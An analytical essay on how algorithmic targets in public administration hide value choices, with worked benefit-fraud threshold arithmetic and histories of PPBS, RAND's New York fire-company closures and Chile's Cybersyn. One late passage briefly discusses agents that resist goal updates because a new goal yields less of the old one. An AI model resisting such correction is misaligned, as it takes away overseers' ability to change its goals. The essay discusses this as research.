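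Developers must also decide how much worse one kind of error is than another. Manley (2020), in *Machine learning and the myth of neutral decision making*, describes a tool by Durham Constabulary and the University of Cambridge that gives more weight to "dangerous errors", such as bailing someone who then commits a violent offence, than to "cautious errors", such as refusing bail to someone who would not have reoffended. As a result, it makes about twice as many cautious errors as dangerous ones. Durham made this choice explicitly, but developers often weight all errors equally and may not notice that this is a choice too. If nobody in the agency notices the choice, the public can hardly see it. According to *Limits of value transparency in machine learning*, a design decision is value-laden if a different decision would have changed the effects on things people value, whether or not anyone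 was thinking about values.

Operational managers usually set the threshold, often according to how many cases their staff can investigate. An agency that has the staff for 1,500 investigations a year will tend to choose a threshold that flags 1,500 claims. It will also tend to keep the threshold confidential so that fraudsters can't aim just below it.

Senior officials decide, within the law, what happens to a flagged claimant. Claimants see this choice clearly because they get the letter. The choice also affects how much harm a false positive does. If the agency telephones the cleaner with the out-of-date address, the mistake might take ten minutes to fix, but if it stops the payment, the cleaner could lose their home. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from an invented welfare system, that reducing false positives is not enough and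 somebody must be responsible for limiting the damage to a person's livelihood when errors happen.

The measure of success is often the most public choice, because ministers like to announce how much fraud they have stopped. But that figure usually comes only from claims the system flagged. Unless the agency also investigates a random sample of the other claims, nobody can tell how many overpayments the system missed or whether it does better than selecting claims at random.

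### Choosing between two thresholds

Suppose an agency handles 100,000 claims and is seriously overpaying 2,000 of them. For simplicity, assume the other claimants have done nothing wrong. Its analysts offer the minister two thresholds.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Serious overpayments found | 600 | 1,000 |
| People wrongly investigated | 900 | 4,000 |
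| Serious overpayments missed | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 40% | 20% |

The loose threshold finds 400 more overpayments and wrongly investigates 3,100 more people, or 7.75 for each extra case found.

The strict threshold is more accurate than the loose one. It produces 2,300 mistakes (900 false positives and 1,400 missed overpayments) and classifies 97.7 per cent of claims correctly, while the loose one produces 5,000 mistakes and classifies 95 per cent correctly. But flagging nobody would produce only 2,000 mistakes and be correct for 98 per cent of claims, so if all mistakes are equally bad, the agency should switch the system off.

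So anyone who wants to run the system must think that missing an overpayment is worse than wrongly investigating someone. If it is *w* times as bad, the total harm is 900 + 1,400*w* under the strict threshold and 4,000 + 1,000*w* under the loose one. The two are equal when *w* is 7.75. Someone with a higher *w* should prefer the loose threshold, someone with a *w* between 1.5 and 7.75 should prefer the strict one, and someone with a *w* below 1.5 should prefer to flag nobody.

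The agency cannot work out *w* from its data, because *w* expresses how much someone cares about catching overpayments compared with sparing honest people an investigation. Choosing between the thresholds is therefore a political judgement.

An economist might try to settle it by converting everything to money. Suppose the agency recovers $3,000 from each overpayment and spends $200 on each investigation. The loose threshold brings in another $1.2 million and costs another $700,000, so the agency gains $500,000, not counting what the extra 3,100 wrongly investigated people lose. If they lose more than about $161 each on average, their losses outweigh the agency's gain. A phone call probably does less harm than that, but stopping a month's payment can easily do more. Someone would still have to decide whether a dollar lost by a poor household matters more than a dollar gained by the treasury.

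Supporters of the loose threshold could fairly object that the table ignores deterrence, because people cheat less when they expect checks. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models this effect. In its model, more auditing deters cheats from applying, but only up to a certain level. Past that level, more audits just flag more honest applicants, and with still more audits, qualified people stop applying. An agency should try to find that level, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh the remaining mistakes.

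The table also makes the options look narrower than they are. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) challenges the common habit of reading formal trade-offs in machine learning, such as accuracy against fairness, as direct conflicts between social values. The same caution applies to the figure of 7.75, which comes from one model and one set of records. Better address data might lower it, and a gentler first contact would make it matter less. If parliament debated only whether to be strict or loose, it could miss both improvements.

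### The same files with a different target

Suppose the finance ministry changes the target to money recovered. A single claimant has a 60 per cent chance of having received $1,000 too much, so an investigation would recover $600 on average. A family with three children and a high rent has a 10 per cent chance of having received $8,000 too much, or $800 on average. The agency would have investigated the single claimant first under the old target, but now it starts with the family, although nine out of ten such families were not overpaid.

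The treasury and people with small overpayments gain from this change. Large families and disabled people with high awards lose, because a mistake in a large award is worth more to recover. Some of the worst fraudsters may also gain. An organised gang that claims under false names and empties the account leaves little to recover, so its claims would move down the list. Tax authorities face a similar choice when they select returns to audit.

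The agency could also use its files to look for people it pays too little. Suppose it is underpaying 2,000 claimants and the model performs exactly as before. With the loose threshold, the agency finds 400 more people it owes money and sends pointless letters to 3,100 more. That is still 7.75 pointless letters for each additional person found, but hardly anyone would hesitate to choose the loose threshold. Claimants gain, taxpayers pay more, and investigators may have less time for fraud. People who never claimed get no help, because the agency has no file on them.

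### What a written target gives critics

A caseworker who always checked people with irregular hours first never had to state a ratio. Coyle and Weller (2020), in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*, argue that machine learning may expose such trade-offs because someone has to state the objective explicitly. An opposition politician who has the table can ask the minister why 7.75 wrongful investigations are acceptable to find one more overpayment, and can promise voters a different threshold. That question would be much harder to ask about the unrecorded habits of a few thousand caseworkers.

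Kleinberg and colleagues argue in more detail that discrimination can be easier to detect when a machine-learned system is used. When a person rejects a job applicant, a court may never learn why, because the person may lie or not know. A machine-learned system involves two programs that people often confuse. The trainer learns from old cases and produces the screener, which scores new ones. People choose the outcome, the available inputs and the old cases for the trainer, and a court can examine each choice. The court can also experiment on the screener, for instance by changing the cleaner's hours to regular ones and seeing whether the score drops below the threshold. An outside expert could train a rival model on the same data to check whether the agency had deliberately built a poor one.

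This works only if the agency keeps its data and records and has to hand them over. Kleinberg and colleagues say so, and warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Some systems retrain so often that nobody stores the version used for a particular decision.

Human decisions are also a little less opaque than this comparison suggests. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure unjustified disparities in both, such as when one group does better than similarly qualified members of another. Researchers can therefore find a pattern in caseworkers' decisions without knowing what the caseworkers were thinking, but they still can't rerun a caseworker's decision on the same file with one fact changed.

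Proving discrimination also addresses only some of the possible objections to a system. The loose threshold could lead to 4,000 wrongful investigations, spread across groups in exact proportion to their share of the population. A court looking for discrimination might find none, but critics would still have good reason to dispute the threshold.

Caputo (2026) goes further in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, arguing that AI could make government in general easier to oversee. Governments need experts to deal with complicated problems, but courts, legislators and the public then struggle to understand what the experts do. In the United States, the procedures meant to fix this have become a burden themselves. Changing one number in an air quality standard took three years and a 200-page explanation, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments. Caputo thinks overseers could use AI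 to examine such records with little effort, provided the law changes too. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. The law would specify when an update changes the rule so much that the agency must go through a new public procedure. Judges would defer to agencies that had audited their systems to a set standard.

The trigger might be the most useful of these in the benefit example. Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one would expose 3,100 more people to wrongful investigation without any change to the law. If the trigger covered thresholds, the agency would have to defend the move in public before making it.

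Having judges defer to audits would help less. Caputo expects AI to work best on routine, high-volume decisions, including benefit claims, and to be most dangerous on questions of value, where software may make a political choice look neutral. A benefit system involves both, because applying a threshold is routine but choosing it is a question of value. An audit could show that either threshold performs as documented, and a judge who deferred to the audit would have no reason to ask which was better. Caputo would leave that question to democratic institutions, so the dossier helps only if someone in those institutions reads it and has the power to act.

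### Agreements that depend on vagueness

Exact goals can also make it harder to pass laws. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, one of Kleinberg's co-authors, argued much as Lindblom did that people who disagree about fundamental questions can still make law together. They may agree to protect an endangered species, some because they feel a duty to nature and others because they hope for new medicines. They may also agree on a broad principle, such as equality, and decide later how to apply it. "Reduce benefit fraud" is one such principle. A politician who wants to protect the good name of honest claimants can vote for it alongside one who mainly wants to cut spending. If they had to agree on *w* first, they might never pass the law.

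In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, Diane Coyle, Weller's co-author, notes that governments could set criteria for emergency business loans during the pandemic without deciding whether the aim was to save jobs or recover the money. She argues that automating the decision forces a government to specify an objective, and that compromises work by "politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions".

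That seems right for machine-learned scores but too strong for administrative AI in general. A program with fixed rules can apply whatever loan criteria the politicians agreed on without needing an objective. An AI agent can act on an instruction as vague as "balance jobs against repayment". The politicians' compromise stays on paper, while the model decides the trade-off in thousands of separate cases, perhaps in a consistent direction that nobody chose. So agents may remove the pressure to be explicit that Coyle and Weller describe.

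Vagueness about the goal did damage in another of Coyle's examples. In 2020, when the pandemic had stopped school examinations, the British government used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers predicted. It gave most weight to each school's past results, so it marked down the best pupils at schools that usually did badly. It left out small classes, which spared many private schools. The government wanted to prevent grade inflation but had not said so publicly beforehand. Coyle thinks that if it had, statisticians might have warned it. After a few days of uproar, the government went back to the teachers' grades. The protest worked quickly, probably in part because so many families saw the results at once. By contrast, people who receive letters from a benefit agency get them one at a time and may never meet.

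A vague agreement can also stop an argument too soon. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) recommends incompletely theorised agreements for AI policy as a stopgap for urgent problems. It warns that settling too early may cut off the conversation that would have led both sides to prefer a different policy.

Sunstein's endangered species example suggests that members of a parliament could agree on a published threshold for different reasons. Some might support the strict threshold because they fear for honest claimants, and others because they think investigators cost too much. Publishing the threshold and its expected errors would not commit any of them to a theory of welfare. Publication would make some compromises harder to reach, but claimants bear the errors either way, and they have a good case for knowing how many their representatives accepted.

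### When outsiders cannot read the target

A target that only the agency and its supplier can read is not much more useful to critics than an official's habit. Governments often keep fraud detection systems secret so that people cannot game them, but *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) notes that a Dutch court's 2020 ruling against one such system confirmed the importance of transparency. Secrecy is reasonable for some details, such as the exact weights, because a fraudster who knew them could adjust a claim to fit. But knowing that the loose threshold wrongly flags 4,000 people is unlikely to help a fraudster, and voters need that figure. Some cities publish registers of the algorithms they use.

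Contracts can create the same problem even when nobody decides to be secretive. If a supplier owns the model and treats its workings as a trade secret, the agency may be unable to answer a journalist's question. It may also have to pay for every change. A government that wants critics to be able to inspect a target therefore has to secure rights to the data, the tests and the old versions before it signs.

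Technical complexity is partly a choice. Coyle's Brookings essay says that larger models generally perform better but are harder to understand, so governments may have to give up some performance for clarity. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that they should use models people can understand, instead of building opaque ones and trying to explain them afterwards. The loss in performance may often be small. Manley describes a study in which 160 teams used rich data to predict how children's lives would turn out. The best models were not very accurate and only slightly beat a simple model with four variables. A complex model may have a larger advantage on a benefit agency's data, but the agency should have to show that before it buys an opaque one, because councillors can debate a four-variable model more easily.

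### Why no stated goal covers every case

Even if the government publishes everything and the public accepts the target, the target will still be incomplete. AI researchers call part of this difficulty the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting an AI system to do what the relevant people want when they can describe it only imperfectly. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares it to the problem of incomplete contracts, which economists and lawyers have studied for decades.

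Nobody can write a complete contract, one that specifies what each party gets for every possible action in every possible situation. People fail to foresee things, drafting takes time and money, and some important facts can't be proved in court. Sometimes the parties leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate when they know more or want a judge to settle any dispute. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the instructions for an AI system have gaps for similar reasons, and call such misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

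They illustrate this with a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward covers only boxes. A human worker with an equally narrow contract would walk around the vase, knowing that the employer would be angry and a court might award damages. Customs and institutions outside the contract thus supply obligations that the contract leaves out.

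Benefit rules also fail to cover many situations that matter. Suppose the agency stops payments to anyone who fails to send bank statements within 14 days, and a flood closes every bank in town. A sensible caseworker would wait. A fixed-rule program would stop the payments unless someone had planned for floods, and a fraud score has no bearing on the deadline. An AI agent might well wait. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the contract argument to language models and notes that developers cannot list the right action for every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that systems learn to predict what the surrounding community would condemn.

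That could spare many people absurd decisions, but predicting a court's ruling differs from letting the court decide. Judges sometimes change their minds when they hear a new kind of case. If agents quietly settle such cases by following the judges' past views, fewer will reach a judge. An agency would need to send some of its doubtful cases to people who can change the rule, even when the agent is fairly sure of the answer.

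The contract comparison also applies to targets that are easy to measure. If a school pays teachers by test scores, the teachers may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can be better. Similarly, a benefit agency that cannot measure claimants' trust may do better to recover money less aggressively than it could.

The comparison works less well when we ask who gives the instructions. Either party to an ordinary contract can refuse to sign it, but the cleaner never agreed to the benefit agency's target. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that any coherent measure of social welfare will conflict with some people's values. So when a court or a parliament fills a gap in the target, it may be making a new choice, with winners and losers, instead of discovering what the public meant.

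### Aligning a system to a goal that will change

Public goals also change, and a system can help change them. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that using AI may shift the values by which people later judge it. Five years of letters to people with irregular hours might persuade the public that such people often cheat. Voters might then support the loose threshold partly because the agency had been sending those letters.

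One response is to build AI that adapts as a society's norms change. Hadfield (2025) argues for this in *Alignment is social*, saying that fixed documents such as constitutions are not enough. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute similarly describes democracy as resisting complete, static specification. It also points out that a stable legal order lets people change the rules without chaos, as when a legislature starts requiring seat belts.

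A benefit agency has to adapt through that kind of authorised change. If an agent became stricter because it noticed growing hostility to claimants in the newspapers, it would be responsive in a sense, but nobody would have voted for the new policy. A public system needs to keep its goal steady while people argue about it, and change promptly when the body with authority over the goal decides on a new one.

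*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) proposes that people use simulations to explore alternative goals in separate branches, while the working system keeps the authorised goal until a revised one is approved through the proper decision process. A parliamentary committee could compare the overpayment and underpayment targets this way without affecting anyone's payments, though whoever picks the alternatives can still steer the debate. AI might also widen the choice. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that it can bring up options people would otherwise have missed, although it can also disrupt the setting of goals.

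An agent that pursues a goal may have reason to avoid a new one, because under the new goal it would achieve less of the old one. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives the agent an explicit choice to accept or reject each update, and looks for ways to construct goals under which it accepts. This matters more for capable agents than for fraud scores, which cannot resist a change and which a programmer can quickly replace. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) warns that records of goals quickly go out of date, and that a system may act against a goal even when the record is accurate.

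In most agencies, the harder obstacles are likely to be ordinary ones, such as existing contracts and missing data. Suppose parliament votes to replace the search for overpayments with a search for underpayments. The existing contract may get in the way because, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note about contracts in general, the first agreement sets the terms for bargaining over the next. And after years of looking for overpayments, the agency may have almost no record of whom it underpaid, so there would be little data to train the new model on. To have that data by the time of the vote, the agency would have had to check a random sample of claims for underpayments all along, though its target gave it no reason to.

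## Earlier attempts to replace politics with technical management

Proposals to hand political questions to people with technical knowledge go back about two centuries, and O'Reilly's "algorithmic regulation" is a recent one. Most were never tried, but governments tried a few and left some record of what happened to political dispute.

In 1819 the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon asked readers to imagine that France suddenly lost its best scientists, engineers, bankers, farmers and craftsmen. He thought the country would collapse, whereas losing the royal family, the ministers and the richest landowners would sadden people but leave everything working. He wanted scientists and industrialists to manage public affairs as a common enterprise, with much less need for anyone to give orders.

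Friedrich Engels took up the idea in *Anti-Dühring* (1878). He saw the state as the means by which one class holds down another. Once society as a whole owned the factories and the land, he argued, there would be no classes, so "the government of persons" would give way to "the administration of things".

Engels's prediction depends on the premise that serious political conflict comes from class. But people who own a railway in common can still disagree about whether to run trains to a mountain village at a permanent loss. The Soviet Union, whose founders cited Engels, is a poor test of his prediction because its rulers ended open dispute by force rather than through good administration. They banned rival parties and, in 1921, organised factions within their own party.

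Technocracy Inc., an American movement led by the engineer Howard Scott, had a more detailed plan. It blamed the Depression on money and prices, and wanted to abolish both along with elected government. Engineers would measure the energy used to produce everything on the continent and give every adult an equal share of it in certificates. The heads of each industry and service would form the governing board. The movement was a national craze in the winter of 1932–33 but never governed anything. The historian William Akin, in *Technocracy and the American Dream* (1977), attributed its decline to the lack of a workable political theory for bringing about the change. Giving everyone the same amount was also a major political choice that no measurement of energy could justify.

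### Habermas on technical and practical questions

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas tried to explain why ordinary governments also like to present their choices as technical. In *Technology and Science as "Ideology"* (1968) he separated technical questions, about how to reach a given end, from practical ones, which in his vocabulary are about how people want to live together. His argument goes roughly like this:

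- Modern governments have to keep the economy growing and stable, and citizens judge them by whether they manage it.
- Avoiding a recession looks like a technical problem, so governments present their policies as solutions that experts have found.
- Most citizens have little to add to a technical solution, so politics shrinks to choosing between teams of administrators.
- Practical questions, such as who should gain from growth, still get answers, but without public discussion.

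In a related essay, Habermas favoured an arrangement in which experts and politicians keep correcting each other and the public takes part. An expert might tell voters what they would have to give up to achieve their aims, and voters might then change their aims or ask the expert to look for another option.

Habermas's essay came out in 1968, when there was plenty of political argument in Paris, Prague and Chicago. He singled out student protest as a conflict that technical language had failed to absorb. His account is still difficult to test, because that would take evidence that officials' technical descriptions of an issue caused people to stop arguing about it. Three programmes that governments carried out offer at least a partial check.

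### Programme budgeting in Washington

In the early 1960s, most of the US federal budget listed what agencies bought, such as staff time, buildings and supplies. After bargaining with the White House and Congress, each bureau usually got a little more money than the year before. Robert McNamara brought a different method, the planning-programming-budgeting system (PPBS), to the Defense Department in 1961, and President Lyndon Johnson extended it to civilian agencies on 25 August 1965.

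An agency now had to state its objectives, group its spending under them, compare the costs and effects of different ways to reach each one, and project the results several years ahead. For instance, the Navy's missile submarines and the Air Force's bombers went under one heading because both existed to deter a nuclear attack. Each service had good reason to avoid being compared with the other, but analysts could now ask which one deterred an attack at lower cost.

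The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked the method's claim to neutrality in *The Political Economy of Efficiency* (1966). He did not object to finding the cheapest way to reach an aim that somebody else had set. But he argued that analysts seldom receive an aim clear enough for that, and that when they clarify or change it to make their study possible, they are making policy.

Wildavsky also argued that cost-benefit analysis rests on a political theory, because it uses market values to measure what people want and so accepts the existing distribution of income. Suppose a city can afford only one flood wall, either at a site with 100 houses worth $500,000 each or at a site with 300 houses worth $100,000 each. The first wall would protect $50 million of property and the second $30 million, but the second would protect three times as many families. The city council may still prefer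 the first wall, but it can't justify putting property ahead of families by arithmetic alone.

Wildavsky's broadest point was that a reform that saves money could still do more harm than good if it damages the way institutions make decisions. Bargaining between bureaus lets people with conflicting aims reach a settlement and return to it the next year, although it looks wasteful. He thought few people were studying this kind of harm with nearly as much energy as they gave to economic efficiency.

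Charles Schultze, who ran the federal budget office when the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS) began, argued in *The Politics and Economics of Public Spending* (1968) that analysis could be part of political disputes over the budget without replacing them. He accepted that budgets come out of bargaining. But farmers, shipbuilders and generals already had advocates in that bargaining, and he thought it would go better if some participants argued for efficiency.

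Events mostly bore Schultze out. Congress kept voting money under the old budget headings. In 1967, a Senate subcommittee under Henry Jackson opened an inquiry into PPBS that gave its critics a platform. Agencies produced extensive paperwork that had little effect on their budgets, and in 1971 the Nixon administration stopped requiring PPBS, though the Defense Department kept its own version. Political dispute easily survived the system. Established routines survived too, and they may have done more than any open argument to end it.

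In a 1978 article quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Has program budgeting failed the world over?* (2020), Wildavsky later argued that budgets listing staff and supplies are easier to change because those categories do not tie money to a purpose. When money is tied to an objective, a government can hardly drop the objective without also dropping the organisation that depends on the money, so the goal may outlast its supporters. The civilian agencies provide little evidence for or against this, since most never really moved their money into the new categories. The argument seems to apply better to a benefit agency that has bought a fraud model, trained investigators to follow its scores and promised the treasury the proceeds.

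### Fire companies in New York

New York City went further by using models to help decide which neighbourhoods lost a fire engine. In 1968, Mayor John Lindsay's administration brought in the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with roots in Air Force planning. Fire alarms had risen from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968 while firefighting resources hardly grew, according to Green and Kolesar (2004), in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*. Some fire companies (each an engine or ladder truck with its crew) were answering more than 8,000 alarms a year, nearly one an hour. Kolesar worked on the project himself, but the account is fairly candid.

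Until then, the number and location of fire companies had depended a good deal on pressure on the city. In 1968 the firefighters' unions used a workload arbitration to make the city open 16 companies in poor neighbourhoods, as Wallace and Wallace (2017) recount in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, an extract from their 1998 book. Most were "second sections", backup companies attached to overworked ones. RAND's researchers wanted to base such decisions on measurement.

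The department's stated goal was to reduce loss of life and property, but the researchers targeted response time, the time a company takes to reach a fire. Thomson (2012), writing from the trade's point of view in the magazine *Fire Engineering*, quotes a passage in which they presumed that faster arrival would save lives and property "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown". Nobody in the department knew how fast its engines travelled, so the team fitted them with stopwatches, some of which ended up smashed against firehouse walls.

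The most useful result was a simple rule. The average distance to a fire varies with the square root of the area divided by the number of available companies:

average distance ≈ constant × √(area ÷ available companies)

In a district with 16 available fire companies and an average distance of half a mile, closing one company raises the average by about 3 per cent, or 87 feet. In a second district of the same size, with 4 companies and an average of one mile, closing one raises it by about 15 per cent, or more than 800 feet. If the aim is to keep average distances short, the first district should lose the company unless it has more than nine times as many alarms as the second.

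But the first district may have 16 companies because it has so many fires. Thomson describes the resulting cycle. In good years the city adds companies where buildings burn, which shortens response times there. In bad years it targets the same places for cuts because their response times are short. Not all companies are available at any given time, either. On a summer evening in the Bronx, about half were typically already out on a call.

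The researchers did allow for some of this. According to the fire commissioner, John O'Hagan, the department sorted the city into 21 regions with seven types of fire hazard, and looked for regions where engines arrived faster than in others of the same type. Green and Kolesar report that Kenneth Rider, a member of the team, later built a model with an adjustable setting for the trade-off between the fastest average response across a city and equal response times in its regions. Critics could dispute a written value choice like that setting, but it was designed for fire managers to adjust, and Rider's model went to Jersey City and Tacoma.

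#### Which companies closed

In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and moved seven others, according to the project team's own account, *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*. When the city's finances collapsed, the mayor's office asked for more cuts. Green and Kolesar count 24 company locations closed by 1978, with 10 companies permanently disbanded. The Wallaces count 35 companies cut between 1972 and 1975. The totals differ at least partly because people disagree about whether a company that moved or took a new number had closed.

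Many second sections were among the losses. Wolfe, in *Instances of Errors, Misrepresentations, Speculation and Analytic Deficiencies*, names seven that the city disbanded outright. Engine 217-2 in Brooklyn closed in 1972, followed in 1974 by Engines 41-2 and 50-2 and Ladder 17-2 in the Bronx, Engine 103-2 in Brooklyn, and Engine 91-2 and Ladder 26-2 in Manhattan. Companies that the unions had won through open dispute in 1968 thus disappeared within about six years, partly because of a calculation. Wolfe, who appears to be a relative of O'Hagan, was rebutting a hostile book about O'Hagan, and insists that RAND was never in the room when the department made its decisions. But RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) says that recent changes in the number and location of companies relied partly on RAND's analysis.

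#### Who objected, and where it got them

Unions and residents fought the cuts. In *Maye v. Lindsay* (1972), opponents asked the US District Court for the Southern District of New York to declare that the city's way of providing fire protection violated the Fourteenth Amendment. In *Towns v. Beame* (1974), they asked the same court to stop eight closings that the city had announced on 27 November and scheduled for 14 December. The judge heard evidence on 12 and 13 December and ruled on the 13th.

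The plaintiffs argued that the closings discriminated by race. The judge accepted, for the sake of argument, that seven of the eight areas had mostly minority residents, which was enough to require the city to justify the closings. The city did so with RAND's reports, a chief's testimony and O'Hagan's affidavit. The judge found that the city had used only "neutral, non-racial, scientific and empirical data" to choose which companies to close, and called their location a "fortuitous circumstance".

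This is close to what Habermas feared. The judge treated the data as settling the matter, and nobody in the ruling asks why the city measured response time and not deaths, damage or exhausted crews. But the law accounts for much of this narrow focus. The judge held that fire protection is not a fundamental constitutional right and that the quality of city services is a matter for elected politicians, so a city that picked companies by seniority might have won too. Green and Kolesar say only that the strong analysis was "a factor" in defeating the lawsuits, which seems about right.

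Opponents with more leverage did better. The researchers found that the city kept the same number of companies on duty all day although alarms peaked in the evening. They designed several staffing plans to fix this, but the firefighters' union defeated all of them. *Improving Fire Department Productivity*, by Swersey, another member of the RAND team, reports that an analysis in Trenton, New Jersey, found the city could have better protection with fewer companies, but the mayor dropped the plan under pressure in an election year. Swersey also mentions that New York closed one station during the Super Bowl in 1988, presumably because the neighbours would be watching television and less likely to protest.

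Abraham Beame openly opposed the RAND contract when he was the city's chief financial officer. As mayor from 1974, he found RAND's method useful once he had to save money, and he presided over fire company closings that used its models. The institute shut in September 1975, but by then the fire department had its own planning division to carry on the work.

The target lasted even longer. In 2011 the department proposed closing 20 more companies, using response times as one of three criteria. Thomson looked at these and the six that closed in 2003, and found that 21 of the 26 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls. The City Council and the mayor kept the 20 open in that summer's budget agreement. Nearly forty years on, critics could still win a budget fight, but the department was still using the measure they opposed.

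#### Whether the cuts burned the Bronx

Besides criticising a proxy, the Wallaces argue that the cuts set off an epidemic of fires and abandonment that destroyed poor neighbourhoods. Wolfe replies that the disputed backup companies made up less than 4 per cent of the total, and that civilian fire deaths fell from 310 in 1970 to 245 in 1975. Neither figure settles the dispute, since a small cut in the wrong place can do great damage and deaths can fall because people move away. According to Temple University (2025), the historian Bench Ansfield argues that landlords set the most destructive fires to collect insurance. Arson and slower firefighting could easily have made each other worse.

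The response-time target contributed to this uncertainty. If the city had also published figures on deaths and damage around each closed fire company, residents would have had stronger evidence to argue with in 1974. Instead, the Wallaces spent years assembling the case, and they say the National Institutes of Health did not review their request for funding.

### Cybersyn in Chile

Salvador Allende's socialist government, elected in Chile in 1970, nationalised factories but had far too few experienced people to run them all. It invited the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help. According to Medina's *Designing freedom, regulating a nation*, Beer and a small Chilean team worked for ten days on a plan consistent with Allende's socialism, and Beer then presented it to the president. The result was Project Cybersyn, which ran from 1971 to 1973.

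Engineers drew a model of each factory and picked a few daily indicators, such as output, stocks of raw material and the share of workers absent. Factories sent the figures to Santiago by telex, a network of teleprinters. A program compared them with the expected range and warned the factory if something looked wrong. The warning would go up to the next level of management only if the factory failed to fix the problem within a set time. The design was supposed to replace slow ministerial supervision and keep ministers out of problems that a factory could handle itself.

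Cybersyn's designers did not set out to remove politics from the economy. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Project Cybersyn*, Allende had promised socialism by constitutional means, with free elections and a free press, and worker participation was one of his government's priorities. Beer wanted workers to help build the models of their own factories, since they knew the work better than any visiting engineer. He also proposed a simple meter that people could use at home to show the government how content they were. By his own account, he was describing the system's levels to Allende and was about to say that the top one was the president when Allende interrupted to say that it was the people.

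In the factories, engineers dealt mostly with managers, and workers had little part in deciding what to measure. Even a worker who had helped choose the indicators would have influenced how the factory tracked its output, not whether it should make refrigerators or tractors. Beer's meter had a similar limit, because someone turning a dial towards "unhappy" can't explain why or suggest an alternative.

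In October 1972, truck owners opposed to Allende went on strike and tried to bring the country to a halt. The government used the telex network to find out where goods were running short and which loyal drivers could reach them, and it survived the strike. Within about a year, a tool for managing production was serving one side in a bitter national dispute. The strikers would have had reason to distrust any claim that the network was merely technical.

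Chile never fully implemented Cybersyn, and a military coup ended Allende's government on 11 September 1973, as Medina (2011) recounts in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*. The coup closed Congress and ended open political dispute as well as Cybersyn, so it should not be counted as a victory of politics over technocracy. Nobody can know how elected Chilean politicians would have responded to a finished version.

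### Numbers as a defence against dispute

These programmes were unusual, but *Legitimacy practices, algorithms, and the new bureaucratic quantification* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) examines more routine government, using over 50 years of reports by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Abdu and Jacobs treat algorithms as the latest stage in a long history of governing by numbers. Agencies constantly have to defend their authority and independence against outside intervention, and Abdu and Jacobs argue that the adoption of algorithms reveals a shift in what the state regards as legitimate grounds for that authority. They conclude that this has changed how legitimacy is understood and performed across government, with consequences for which values count.

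According to Abdu and Jacobs, in *Public Administration*, Americans who wrote about public administration in the early twentieth century saw it as carrying out the legislature's will without politics, and only later did people come to see officials' work as political in itself. An agency that can no longer claim merely to obey the legislature has good reason to look for another neutral-sounding defence.

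In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter described how that can happen. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, developed strict cost-benefit rules largely because powerful opponents kept challenging its projects. Dispute came first, the reverse of the order in Habermas's account, and the agency turned to numbers to protect itself. New York's fire department used RAND's reports in much the same way in 1974.

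If that is common, more technical language in government may be as much a sign of lively dispute as a cause of its decline. Researchers can't use audit reports to tell the two apart. The reports record how agencies and auditors justify decisions to each other, and those justifications may differ a good deal from what a resident or a claimant would accept.

### How far the comparison goes

In most of these cases, politics came back quickly or never left, which should reassure people who think that technical management simply ends political argument. But the record over-represents programmes that caused disputes, because disputes lead to court rulings and critical books. RAND's model for allocating police patrol cars went to more than 40 American police departments with far less public attention. Some changes that drew little attention also deserved little argument, such as New York's decision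 to station ambulances near the people who call them and not only at hospitals. Dividing patrol cars between rich and poor districts deserved more, and there is little historical evidence about whether residents knew that a model was involved.

Analysis sometimes also informed public debate. Green and Kolesar report that in Grosse Pointe Park, Michigan, a study of response times and costs helped persuade voters to approve a merger of the police and fire departments in a referendum. These voters had the figures before they decided, which New York's residents in effect did not.

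Present systems differ from these earlier ones in scale. New York's models informed a few dozen decisions about fire companies, and each decision affected a whole neighbourhood, whose residents could complain to a union and an assembly member. A fraud-scoring system can affect 100,000 people individually. A machine-learned system can also determine how individuals are treated, whereas PPBS only influenced the budgets of the agencies that dealt with those individuals.

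AI agents are also much faster. In 1974, opponents had 17 days between the announcement and the closings, which was barely enough time to get before a judge. An AI agent could refuse a thousand permits in a morning, before anyone had a chance to object.

The New York fire project was limited more by a shortage of skilled people than by money. It cost about $500,000 a year, less than running one fire company. The team spent months cleaning up punch cards before it could analyse anything, and it had to promise its academics publishable papers to keep them. An agency today can buy a working model and copy it to every office, so a shortage of analysts will no longer keep such systems rare. Critics could use the models too. If the city released the data, a residents' group could now rerun a closure plan to measure deaths instead of response times.

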